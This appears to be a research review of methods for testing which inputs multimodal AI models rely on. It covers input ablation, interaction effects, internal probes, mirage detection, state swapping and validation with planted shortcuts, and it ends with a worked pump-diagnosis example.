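| Sound and video | 35.4% | 39.3% | 69.0% |
| Video | 32.7% | 41.7% | 70.9% |
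| Sound | 26.4% | 37.2% | 67.7% |
| Neither | 28.2% | 48.3% | 68.9% |

When the screenshot was enough to answer the question, removing both the sound and the video raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9 points. Removing only the sound raised it by 2.4 points, and removing only the video lowered it by 2.1. The single removals make it seem that neither input matters much and that the video helps slightly. Either input was enough to cause most of the drop in score, so removing only one did little to improve it.

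The interaction term for these figures is +8.7 points, although the sound and video contained nothing useful to combine. The interaction is positive when two harmful inputs overlap, and also when a task needs two useful inputs together, so the term can be interpreted only alongside the four values used to calculate it.

Henry and colleagues attribute the drop to interference from irrelevant signals. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, was hardly affected, so this seems to be a weakness of particular models rather than an unavoidable effect of extra inputs.

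*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers similar but weaker evidence. In it, models judged whether another AI agent had correctly completed an office task. The judges received screenshots, a text description of the elements on the screen, or both. Both together worked best for spreadsheets, but screenshots alone worked best for word-processing documents. The word-processing result comes from only 24 attempts, so it could easily be due to chance.

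### When one input dominates training

Adding inputs during training can also make a model worse. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, trained models to classify the style of humour in 2,407 short video performances. A model trained on the words alone was right 74.9% of the time. Joining the words, sound and video into one list of features lowered this to 64.3%. A model that used attention to let each modality's representation draw on the others scored 72.4%.

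To find the cause, Kenneth and colleagues scored each modality's pathway inside the second model separately. The text pathway was right only 56.4% of the time. They call this strong-modality collapse, and argue that mixing in weaker, noisier signals had damaged the text representation.

The video pathway scored 67.4%, while a model given only the video scored about 41%. Attention had evidently carried information from the words or the sound into the video pathway, so some of what the text pathway lost may have moved to other pathways. Once a model has mixed its inputs, removing the text pathway can leave information from the text elsewhere in the model.

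Their remedy leaves the strongest modality's representation unchanged and lets only the weaker modalities use information from it. With the same features, this raised accuracy to 76.9%. Which modality is strongest depends on the task and the encoders. For sarcasm in television sitcoms, a model given only sound scored 78.1%, while models given only words scored at most 72.3%.

Earlier studies, which Kenneth and colleagues summarise, attribute dominance to training that favours whichever input becomes useful first, as it did with the robots that learned from proprioception and neglected their cameras. So if v(A) = v(AB) = 1 and v(B) = 0, B may contain nothing relevant, or the model may never have learned to read it because A was already good enough. If another model trained on B alone does well, that rules out the first explanation.

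### Overlap among the senses

Human senses overlap too. Under the two-out-of-three rule of thumb for balance, v is 1 with two or more senses and 0 otherwise, so a healthy person can lose any one sense and v stays at 1. While proprioception works, the interaction between vision and the vestibular sense is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, as for two inputs with the same information. If proprioception fails, the interaction becomes 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, as for exclusive-or. The patient now needs vision to balance, so they fall when their eyes close.

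In a model, as in a person, two inputs can appear to duplicate each other while a third is working, yet both be necessary when the third fails. Removing a single input from an intact system would not show this.

The body differs from most models in how much its senses overlap for balance and how much practice it has had at balancing without one of them. If a model has had no practice working with missing inputs, the lower values of v(S) partly measure its response to an unfamiliar situation.

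Training can narrow that gap. After an initial period, Kenneth and colleagues gave their models all three modalities in only 40% of examples. Each pair of modalities and each modality alone made up another 10%, with zeros replacing the missing inputs. The models were therefore trained on every combination in the table of v(S) except the one with no inputs.

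## Faults that lie in neither the inputs nor their combination

Classical neurology traces unsteadiness to a lost sense or to a cerebellum that combines the senses badly, but weak legs, a painful foot or a fear of falling can upset the balance of someone with neither problem. Weakness and pain often show while the eyes are open, but a frightened patient may stand well until asked to close their eyes, and then look much like someone with numb feet. People with Parkinson's disease may have sound senses and still adjust their balance too slowly in the dark.

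A model can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with its inputs or how it combines them. It may misunderstand the question, make an arithmetic mistake or write down the wrong answer after working out the right one. Removing an input often gives the same result for all of these faults.

### Eight places for a fault

Suppose an edited photograph shows a dog with five legs, and a vision-language model wrongly answers the question "How many legs does this dog have?"

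| Where the fault lies | What happened |
|---|---|
| Input | The photograph is too blurred to show the fifth leg |
| Encoder | The encoder's output is the same as for a dog with four legs |
| Link to the language model | The component that converts the encoder's output for the language model loses the fifth leg |
| Combination of inputs | The model does not connect the word "legs" with the right parts of the picture |
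| Learned expectations | The model answers 4 because dogs have four legs |
| Reasoning | The model finds two front legs and three back legs, and adds them up to 4 |
| Instruction | The model takes the question to be about dogs in general |
| Output format | The model writes "five", and the grading software accepts only "5" |

If an experimenter removes the photograph, the model will probably answer 4, which is also wrong. In all eight cases it scores 0 with the photograph and 0 without it, so the drop is 0. Concluding that the model ignores pictures would be fair if the fault lies in learned expectations, but wrong if it lies in the output format, because there the model counted the legs correctly.

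Published lists of error types are shorter. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning, has four: visual perception, use of knowledge, understanding of the question, and reasoning. *Seeing with You* (2026) adds mistakes in extracting or formatting the final answer. Under its classification instructions, a mistake is perceptual if a misreading of the picture caused it, even when the reasoning also failed. Such a rule is needed because one response can contain several faults, but it raises the share of errors classified as perceptual.

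### Errors on easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of which include an image. The models failed in 5,823 of 58,752 attempts. About 95% of these failures were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, and 2% were responses that reached the length limit before giving an answer.

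An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Because the judge was one of the 18 models, the researchers repeated the classification with Gemini 4 Carbon, which attributed 72% to perception and chose the same cause as the first judge in 84% of cases.

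The 73% applies to these questions, not to AI errors in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong. It also doesn't establish that the image encoder was at fault, because the judge saw the picture, the question, the correct answer and the model's response, but not the model's internal processing. If a model counts six keys on a ring of seven, the encoder may have missed a key, or the language model may have made poor use of an accurate encoding.

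More reasoning does little to reduce these errors. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered four versions of a question correctly four times each. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, this rate fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for questions about vision. This is consistent with a fault that occurs before the reasoning begins or that the model cannot correct by thinking in words.

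Removing an image could not explain some of the remaining errors. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. In 132 cases, a model made a mistake in a simple procedure on text. In 42 of those, it derived the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

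Refusals also affect the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of the time, but counting its refusals as correct would raise its score for complete consistency from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### A better score without the video

*OmniAssistBench* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as assistants that watch and listen to a user. One task asks for advice suited to what the video shows, such as how to download a program onto the computer on the screen. Gemini-3-Pro scored higher on this task when the researchers removed the video and kept the sound.

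The replies suggest that Gemini-3-Pro scored higher without video because its style changed, rather than because the video had confused it. With video, it tended to write a timestamp followed by a description of what it had seen. Without video, it answered in a conversational style. The scoring rules penalised the timestamps because people do not talk that way. The task has only 20 questions, so a change of style in a few replies could noticeably affect the score. Grading content and style separately would show whether the advice itself had improved.

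In another task, the user makes a request once and the model has to wait for the right moment to carry it out, for example to read out the number plate of the next taxi. All four models tested did better without sound. With sound, they wrongly treated background speech in the video as new instructions and so dropped the original request.

This fault concerns the instruction, since a model can transcribe every word correctly and still fail to identify which words are addressed to it. But removing the sound also removed the user's spoken requests, so Sun and colleagues supplied those as text. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from putting the request in writing, where it could not be confused with background speech. Adding a written request while leaving the sound in place would separate this effect from that of removing the sound.

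The format of a test can also hide a fault. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) asked models how many blocks an object contained and offered five options, the third of which was always correct. Without pictures, Gemma4-31B chose the third option every time and scored 100%. Another task asked how many floors of an object were visible. Without pictures, three models answered "3" to every question and were right 43% of the time.

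### Inferring function from damage

Neuroscientists have long argued about how much they can learn by damaging part of a system and watching what fails. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a processor, whose workings engineers fully understand. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of several video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 kept every game from starting. Removing some of the others kept only one game from starting.

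Each of these transistors is part of a circuit that does something simple, such as adding two numbers, and one game may happen to need that circuit when another doesn't. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might call one of them the "*Donkey Kong* transistor", although its function isn't specific to that game. The experiment correctly shows which transistors the game needs but gives a misleading idea of what they do.

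*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with a parable from 2014. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, selects the few in which only the display is faulty, and finds that they share damage to the video card. She learns that the display needs the video card, but she doesn't learn how a computer works.

Neuropsychologists put more trust in a double dissociation, in which one patient loses skill A and keeps skill B while another loses B and keeps A. David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) showed that this pattern does not prove that each skill has its own part of the brain. He examined a neural network that read words by way of their meanings. Some kinds of damage mainly harmed its reading of concrete words and others its reading of abstract words, although it had no separate component for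 either.

These warnings are mostly about explaining how a system works, and a person can often repair a system without fully understanding it. The neuropsychologist in the parable could fix the displays by replacing the video cards. Romberg misunderstood his patients' disease, but his test still pointed towards the right pathway. Removing an input also has an advantage over removing a transistor, because the experimenter knows what an image or a sound clip contains.

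Removing an input can show that a model needs it for a task, but not how the model uses it. If a model can't make a diagnosis without the X-rays, it needs them, but it might be using the shape of a lung or a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its images.

### Describing the picture in words

Replacing the picture with a correct description can locate a fault more precisely. If the model then succeeds, its reasoning was good enough, and the fault lay in extracting the facts from the picture or in using them together with the question.

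Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, did this with 926 geometry problems. They started from a formal list of the facts in each problem, such as which lines are equal and which angles have which size. From the same list they generated a diagram, a description in words and, on average, about seven short questions that check whether a model can read the individual facts from the diagram. This gives a way to sort the problems that a model gets wrong when it has the diagram:

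| Reads the facts from the diagram | Solves the problem from the description | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Perception |
| Yes | No | Reasoning |
| No | No | Perception and reasoning |
| Yes | Yes | "Multimodal-specific" |

In the last type of error, the model can read every fact and can solve the problem when given those facts in words, but it fails when it has to do both. Chung and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, reduced errors of perception and reasoning. As those errors became less common, this last type made up a growing share of the errors that remained.

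The group contains whatever the other measurements leave unexplained, so it may have more than one cause. A model may have trouble finding the relevant angle in a crowded diagram, which the short questions do not test directly. Lucky guesses can also make an error of perception look like an error of combination. If a model can read five of seven facts and guesses the other two, with two options each, it will get all seven right a quarter of the time.

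Some of these errors may also come from inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one version of a question only weakly predicted failure on closely related versions. A model that makes occasional, unsystematic errors can pass both separate tests and then fail the combined one. Repeating all three tests with reworded questions would show how often this happens.

A description that replaces a picture also selects the facts that matter and leaves out the rest. Geometry suits the method because a short list can contain every fact the solution requires. A complete description of an X-ray is much harder to write, and a radiologist who wrote one would already have done much of the diagnosis.

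### Reading a count from inside the model

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something, such as a count, from a model's internal numbers. If it succeeds, those numbers contain the information in some form. Researchers can probe several stages of a model to look for where the information disappears.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* traced colour counts through the model Qwen3.5-27B. Given two pictures showing opposite sides of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, the model has to count the blocks of each colour. People got all the counts right for 93.3% of objects, the best of 16 models for 7.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B for 3.0%. Yet a probe recovered all the counts for 61.7% of objects from the encoder's output and for 65.0% from the link's output, which the language model receives. So for most objects, neither the encoder nor the link had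 lost the information.

The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 800 objects while the model was not. But training the language model on the same objects, without changing the encoder or the link, raised the model's accuracy from 3.0% to 68.6%. This is better evidence than the probe alone, because the model itself gave the answers from the same visual information. The original failure lay mostly in how the language model used that information.

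Training did not remove every fault. The researchers asked the trained model which colours were most common, which can be worked out from the counts alone. It was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when they gave it its own counts as text. For objects it had counted perfectly, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. So the model could count the blocks and compare the numbers, but it did not reliably do one after the other unless it was given the counts as text. Models without the special training gave answers about the most common colours that matched their own counts for only 21.6% of objects.

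In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) looked for a similar loss in six models by blurring the part of each picture that the question was about. On 83 examples where blurring had hardly affected one of the models, probes on the six models' encoders distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' preferred answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases.

Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between encoder and language model. This gap is hard to interpret because a probe that guessed would be right half the time, which would produce a gap of 0.5 if the model's answer never changed. Keeping the same answer can also be correct, since a blurred dog is still recognisable as a dog. The experiment shows that the encoders registered the blur, but not that the models should have changed their answers.

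A failed probe is also weak evidence. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that a linear probe, which can only add up weighted values, may miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

### Mirages when the picture is present

A mirage is easiest to recognise when the model has no picture to describe. *Mirage Probes* looks inside models for signs of something similar when there is a picture.

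They gave a model each question with and without its picture, and labelled the response it gave with the picture as follows:

- **Mirage-like:** both responses gave the same answer in similar words. The researchers measured similarity on a scale where 0 means no words in common and 1 means the same words in the same proportions, and required more than 0.7.
- **Non-mirage-like:** without the picture, the model expressed uncertainty about the missing image or stated that it could not answer.
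- **Ambiguous:** without the picture, the model answered confidently but differently. The researchers left these responses out.

These labels describe a model's behaviour and can be wrong about its cause. A model might find pneumonia by examining an X-ray and also guess pneumonia without it. If the two responses were worded similarly, the first would count as mirage-like even though the model had used the X-ray. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that reports that an image is missing may still make little use of an image it is given.

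A probe trained on such labels could learn to recognise topics or phrases instead of mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. If the five versions produced both mirage-like and non-mirage-like responses, the researchers took one of each as a contrastive pair. The two responses in a pair concern the same picture and nearly the same question.

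The table gives results for these pairs from two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. The ordinary probe uses the model's internal state when it has the picture. The difference probe uses the difference between that state and the state without the picture. The text classifier uses only the words of the response. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary probe | Difference probe | Text classifier |
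|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Ovis | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 90.8% | 57.7% |
| Ovis | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 79.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 76.2% | 45.5% |

The ordinary probe does better than the text classifier in every row, though some of the margins are small. This suggests that the probe detects something beyond the choice of words. The paper states that the advantage holds for every part of the models that the researchers probed, but its appendix contains an exception. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, a probe on the output of one type of component scored 63.3%, below the text classifier's 66.7%. That dataset has only 18 examples, too few for either figure to be reliable. Probes on the attention components scored up to 81%, but the researchers chose the best component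 by its test score, which tends to exaggerate accuracy.

The difference probe's high scores are less impressive than they look. A response counts as non-mirage-like if the model's response without the picture expressed uncertainty. The probe's input includes the model's internal state from that same run, averaged over parts of the conversation that can include the response's words. The probe may therefore detect the expression of uncertainty itself, which is close to reading the label. A fairer comparison would give the text classifier both responses too.

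The researchers also probed the image encoder and the link to the language model, and found no sign of mirages in either. The encoder could still be at fault. It typically processes the picture before the question has any influence, so its output is identical for both responses in a contrastive pair, and no probe of that output could tell them apart. If the encoder had lost an important detail, it would have lost it in both cases. The researchers' larger dataset was not limited to pairs, so the lack of a signal there is more informative.

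### Two proposed kinds of mirage

The paper argues that mirages have two causes, which it calls textual bias and spurious images. In textual bias, the model works out the answer from the question and ignores the picture. With a spurious image, the model builds false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. Both can produce the same answer with and without the picture, so removing the picture cannot distinguish them. Rewriting questions that give away their answers would help with textual bias but probably not with spurious images.

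In the table, the ordinary probe works best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions with little text. The researchers had GPT-5-mini judge whether a person would need the picture to answer each question. On VQA-RAD, 98% of the mirage-like responses were to questions it judged to need the picture, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The researchers suggest that VQA-RAD produces mostly spurious images and the other two a mixture, which would make mirages on those two harder for a single probe to detect.

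They also measured how much the question helps a model towards the correct answer:

PHI = log *p*(correct answer | question) − log *p*(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

PHI stands for Prior Harnessing Index, and *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer without the picture. For Ovis, the average PHI was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If these are natural logarithms, a typical MMMU-Pro question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable, while a typical VQA-RAD question made it about a third less probable. The text of VQA-RAD questions therefore seems to give Ovis little help, and a mirage there must come from something else.

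If the two kinds of mirage interfere with each other, a probe should work better when it learns from only one of them. The researchers trained separate probes on questions that needed the picture and questions that did not, but accuracy stayed at about 58% to 61%, which counts against the proposal. They attribute this to a difference between what people and models need a picture for. That may be right, but one would expect the same result if the split did not exist.

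VQA-RAD also differs from the other benchmarks in ways such as its many yes/no questions. The researchers present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis and leave the experiments that could test it to later work. One such experiment would be to alter the internal states that the probes detect and see whether the answers change.

### An answer the model could read but did not see

Altering internal states can mislead too. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was in relation to another from the camera's point of view. They compared how well a probe could read the correct direction with how well the model answered, both with the real picture and with a plain grey one. Each question in the table has two possible answers.

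| Direction | Probe | Model, real picture | Model, grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| Front or back | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The second row appears to show hidden knowledge, since the probe is right 94% of the time and the model only 59%. Strengthening the internal signal for "above" and "below" raised the model's accuracy by 21 points, to 79%. The same change raised accuracy by 19 points when the picture was grey, so nearly all of the improvement was unrelated to what the picture showed. Without the grey-picture test, the researchers could have concluded that they had unlocked the model's sense of vertical position.

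Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe had been detecting the model's tendency to answer "above". That can't be the whole explanation, because a constant tendency would not let a probe pick out the cases where the answer is "below", which made up 69% of the questions. The objects' names might let it do so, since lamps are usually above tables. The internal state could also contain visual information that the model does not use. Training the same probe on runs with grey pictures would help distinguish between these two explanations.

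The third row is stranger because the model did worse than chance at telling front from back with the picture, and removing the picture brought it closer to chance. The model was getting information from the picture but using it the wrong way round. Asking whether objects were closer or farther away gave similar results, so the wording did not cause the problem. Noise alone would not make a model consistently wrong, but someone who expected a useful input to raise the score could mistake the picture for an input that merely adds noise.

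The pattern in all three rows also held across a wider group of 14 models. Using a real but unrelated picture instead of a grey one gave similar results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the strangeness of a blank image is unlikely to explain them.

### Swapping internal states between two runs

Researchers can test whether an internal state affects a model's answer by copying that state from one run into another. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, did this with 197 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture is normal and the other is edited to change the correct answer, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. A blur would leave it unclear whether the model should change its answer.

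Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct count for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pictures, it gave the same answer for the edited version.

The researchers used probes to see whether the model had registered the edit. When the model wrongly gave the usual count, a probe at one of the middle layers assigned the true count a probability above 50% in about half of the cases (62.5% in a larger version of the model). In later layers, the usual count became dominant. In those cases, the fault seems to lie in learned expectations, not the encoder. The other cases are less clear, and in some the encoder may never have captured the extra leg.

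The researchers then ran the model on a normal picture and, at a single layer, replaced its internal state at the end of the question with the state from the edited picture. They measured the effect on

margin = score for the true count in the edited picture − score for the usual count

Swapping the state had almost no effect in the early layers. The average increase in the margin was 0.067 at layer 26, 0.223 at layer 27 and 0.301 at the last layer. Nearly all of the jump between layers 26 and 27 came from layer 27's attention step, in which the model draws information from other parts of the input.

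The state at the last layer determines the answer, so 0.301 is the total difference that the edit made. If the scores are logits, as in most language models, this difference raises the odds of the true count over the usual one by only about 35%. That is far too little to overcome a strong expectation, so the model kept answering as if the ostrich had two legs. Layer 27 accounts for about half of the difference.

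A weak effect from an early swap doesn't prove that the early state is unimportant. The researchers replaced the state only at the end of the question and left the rest of the model's information about the normal picture in place, so later layers could use it to undo the change. They also tested swaps in only one small model, although probes in two others showed a similar late influence on the answer.

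It can be hard to know which states to swap. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (*Where To Look?*, 2026) traced which parts of the encoded image most affected a model's answers and found that they often lay outside the region containing the object in question. An experimenter who swapped only the patches covering the ostrich's legs could therefore miss the information the model used to count them.

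## A step-by-step test for input reliance, and how to validate it

The results so far suggest a procedure for finding out which inputs a multimodal model relies on. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, but there is evidence for most of its steps.

### The eight steps

1. Measure performance with every input present. A model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.
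2. Decide what the test is for. To learn whether the model uses an input, remove that input. To learn whether the model is bad at processing an input, keep it and remove the others that could be covering for it.
3. Remove each input in at least two ways, such as omitting it and swapping it with one from another example.
4. Remove inputs in pairs, because two inputs that carry the same information can each seem useless. With three or four inputs, test every combination.
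5. Degrade a remaining input without removing it, as foam does to the signals from a patient's feet.
6. Replace an input with one that points to a different answer, and record which input the model follows.
7. Run one version that states that the input is missing and one that does not.
8. Record refusals, unreadable replies and harmful errors as well as accuracy.

### Details that change the result

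A low starting score can hide the effect of removing an input. Sun and colleagues suggest this as one reason some models' scores fell little without sound or video. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* points out that if models fail without the image, the questions might be unanswerable, so people should try answering them too.

Two ways of removing an image can lower accuracy equally but change a model's answers differently. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, gave seven models yes/no questions from three medical benchmarks. Average accuracy was 76% with the right image and between 54% and 56% with no image, a black image or a wrong one. But the models answered "yes" to about 50% of the questions with no image and only 30% with a black one. If the correct answer had always been "yes", the black image would have seemed far more damaging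 than having no image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) scores shuffled and blank images separately for each model. It also counts the questions that a model gets right with a shuffled image and wrong with the real one.

In a conversation, an evaluator can ask the question before supplying the evidence. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 40.1% to 28.7% after the researchers discounted correct answers that a model had given before receiving the relevant evidence. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 58.8%. Some of the early answers were presumably lucky guesses.

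Degrading an input can reveal problems that removing it would miss. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 273 questions after damaging their text, pictures or sound. At the strongest setting, dropping words and adding visual noise each lowered accuracy by about 11 points on average, while reducing the picture's resolution lowered it by less than one point.

When the picture was very noisy, all 14 models did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. They may have kept relying on text that was no longer good enough, much as Li and colleagues suggested that students with low vision kept relying on their remaining sight. An evaluator should therefore try several levels of damage and check that people can still interpret the damaged inputs. Kang and colleagues' annotators rejected 36% of the pictures and recordings at the strongest setting,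 and the remaining ones may have belonged to easier questions.

Conflicting inputs are easiest to score when each possible answer matches only one of them. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) describes such a test, which combines text, a picture and a sound from different categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments. The model has to choose what the example is "mainly about", and its choice shows which input it followed, but not whether it could have understood the other two.

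The wording of the prompt also affects the results, as it did when researchers asked GPT-5.1 to guess without the image. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, instructions to reason step by step raised Gemini 2.0's accuracy with intact inputs from 89.8% to 95.6%. But when all three inputs were wrong and the model should nearly always have declined to answer, the same instructions lowered its score from 81.8% to 53.0%. The test should use the kind of prompt that the model will receive in practice.

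Unreadable replies can hide an improvement. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tested a model on 510 cases in which it was supposed to follow the sound and ignore a conflicting picture. It did so in 42.8% of cases at first and 43.8% after training in which inputs were sometimes missing. Unreadable replies rose from 0.6% to 14.6% over the same training. Among readable replies, the share that followed the sound rose from 43.0% to 51.1%, so it is worth reporting results both for all replies and for readable ones.

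### What each result leaves open

Most results have more than one possible explanation. The table lists common ones and a test that could help to separate them.

| Result | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor score with all inputs | The model cannot do the task; the grader rejects its format; the questions are faulty | Read some replies; give the questions to people |
| Removing one input changes nothing | The model does not use it; another input carries the same information; gains and losses cancel out | Remove pairs; count the answers that changed |
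| Blanking an input lowers the score but omitting it does not | The blank acts as a signal; the model is unused to blank inputs | Swap in an input from another example |
| Every way of removing an input lowers the score | The model uses the input; it declines to answer without it; it has never practised without it | Count refusals; retrain with the input sometimes missing |
| Removing either of two inputs costs little, but removing both costs a lot | The inputs overlap; losing two inputs at once disrupts the model | Test each input alone; degrade one and remove the other |
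| Removing either of two inputs ruins performance | The task needs both; the model is unused to missing inputs | Give people one input at a time; retrain with gaps |
| The score rises when an input is removed | The input interferes; the style of the replies changes; chance | Grade content and style separately; repeat on new questions |
| Poor score with only one input present | The model processes it badly; it does not contain the answer; the model is unused to having only one input | Give the same input to people or another model; retrain with gaps |
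| The model follows one of two conflicting inputs | It trusts that input more; it cannot interpret the other | Test the other input alone |

### An invented example

Suppose a model diagnoses faults in pumps. It receives a thermal image, a technician's written log and a sound recording, and chooses one of four answers: a worn bearing, a blocked inlet, a loose mounting or no fault. There are 400 test cases, 100 for each answer, so guessing scores 25%. An engineer measures accuracy with every combination of inputs and keeps the question in every test.

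| Inputs present | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, log and sound | 90% |
| Image and log | 89% |
| Log and sound | 88% |
| Image and sound | 62% |
| Log | 85% |
| Image | 60% |
| Sound | 30% |
| None | 26% |

The model's 90% with all inputs is a good enough starting point, and its 26% with only the question and answer options suggests that they reveal little about the correct answer. Removing the sound lowers the score by 1 point, removing the image by 2 and removing the log by 28. Replacing the image with one from another pump gives 87%, compared with 88% when the image is removed, so the method of removal hardly matters here. An engineer who stopped at this point might conclude that the model uses only the log.

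But removing the image and the log together lowers the score by 60 points, twice the sum of the drops from removing each separately. The model scores 60% from the image alone, so it can interpret the image but rarely needs it when the log is available. With the sound absent, the interaction between image and log is 89 − 60 − 85 + 26 = −30 points, which indicates overlap.

The sound adds only 1 to 4 points in any combination. The recordings may not contain the answer, or the model may be bad at interpreting them. As a healthy control, the engineer plays the recordings to experienced technicians, who diagnose 80% of the pumps from sound alone, so the recordings do contain useful information. Even after retraining with inputs sometimes missing, a copy of the model scores only 33% from sound, so lack of practice with missing inputs is unlikely to be the main problem. The model is bad at processing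 sound, and the log and image had been masking this weakness.

Next, the engineer deletes a third of the words in each log. The model scores 80% with all three inputs and 57% without the image. Removing the image now lowers the score by 23 points instead of 2, so the image would matter much more at a plant with poorly written logs. The engineer then swaps in a log from a pump with a different condition, and in 70% of cases the model gives the answer that fits the wrong log. A misfiled log would therefore usually produce a wrong diagnosis.

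Finally, the engineer leaves out the log and compares two prompts.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | Faulty pumps passed as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention the missing log | 248 | 152 | 0 | 90 |
| States that the log is missing | 196 | 84 | 120 | 30 |

Mentioning the missing log lowers accuracy from 62% to 49%, but the model passes only a third as many faulty pumps. The less accurate version is better if a missed fault is dangerous and a technician can examine the other 120 pumps.

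### Models with a known dependence

Doctors can check Romberg's test against an independent diagnosis, such as one from a nerve conduction study. Researchers who remove inputs from an AI model rarely have anything comparable. *Characterizing the Predictive Impact of Modalities with Supervised Latent-Variable Modeling* (2026) calls it an open problem to check an input's importance to a single prediction without a known right answer.

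*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of validation. Its method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), edits an image and a text until the model's answer changes, then restores each original separately to measure its contribution. The paper applies CMA to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases. The text's average share of the contributions rose from 29.8% for cases with short descriptions to 52.7% for those with long ones. This increase is plausible, but nobody knows the correct shares.

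Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a dependence they already know about. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did so with models that classify film reviews and online comments. They enlarged the training data by 20% with examples that contained invented marker words, and let the markers alone determine the correct label. They then ran two checks on new examples with markers:

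- Models trained with the markers were right at least 99.7% of the time.
- Models of the same design, trained without the markers, were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The second check shows that ordinary clues in the text did not help, so the first group of models must have been using the markers. Those models also did almost as well as the others on ordinary examples, so a normal accuracy test would not have exposed the shortcut.

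A model may ignore a planted clue if it can already do the task without it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) deals with this by randomly reassigning labels, which makes the original features less informative or useless. Hasić and colleagues planted a dependence on a whole modality. They paired pictures of digits with text containing an independently chosen number, and trained one classifier to report the digit in the picture and another to report the number in the text. The picture classifier was right 95.4% of the time, which it could not have done without the picture.

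In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in images. To confirm that a model depended on the planted feature, they added the feature to new images and counted how often the model switched to the associated answer. They classed a model as dependent if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every feature.

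This check has two drawbacks as a reference for ablation. Like ablation, it changes an input and observes the output, so it could share some of ablation's errors. Leaving out models between 10% and 85% also removes the hardest cases, which could make ablation look more accurate than it would be in practice. The way the researchers built the training data is a more independent source of evidence.

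### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose researchers train 40 models that depend on the image and 60 that do not. An ablation test flags 34 of the 40 and 9 of the 60.

sensitivity = dependent models flagged / all dependent models = 34/40 = 85%

specificity = other models not flagged / all other models = 51/60 = 85%

The probability that a flagged model has the dependence depends on both these figures and how common the dependence is. If 100 of every 1,000 models in use have it, the test would flag 85 of those 100 and 135 of the other 900, so only 85 of the 220 flagged models (39%) would have the dependence.

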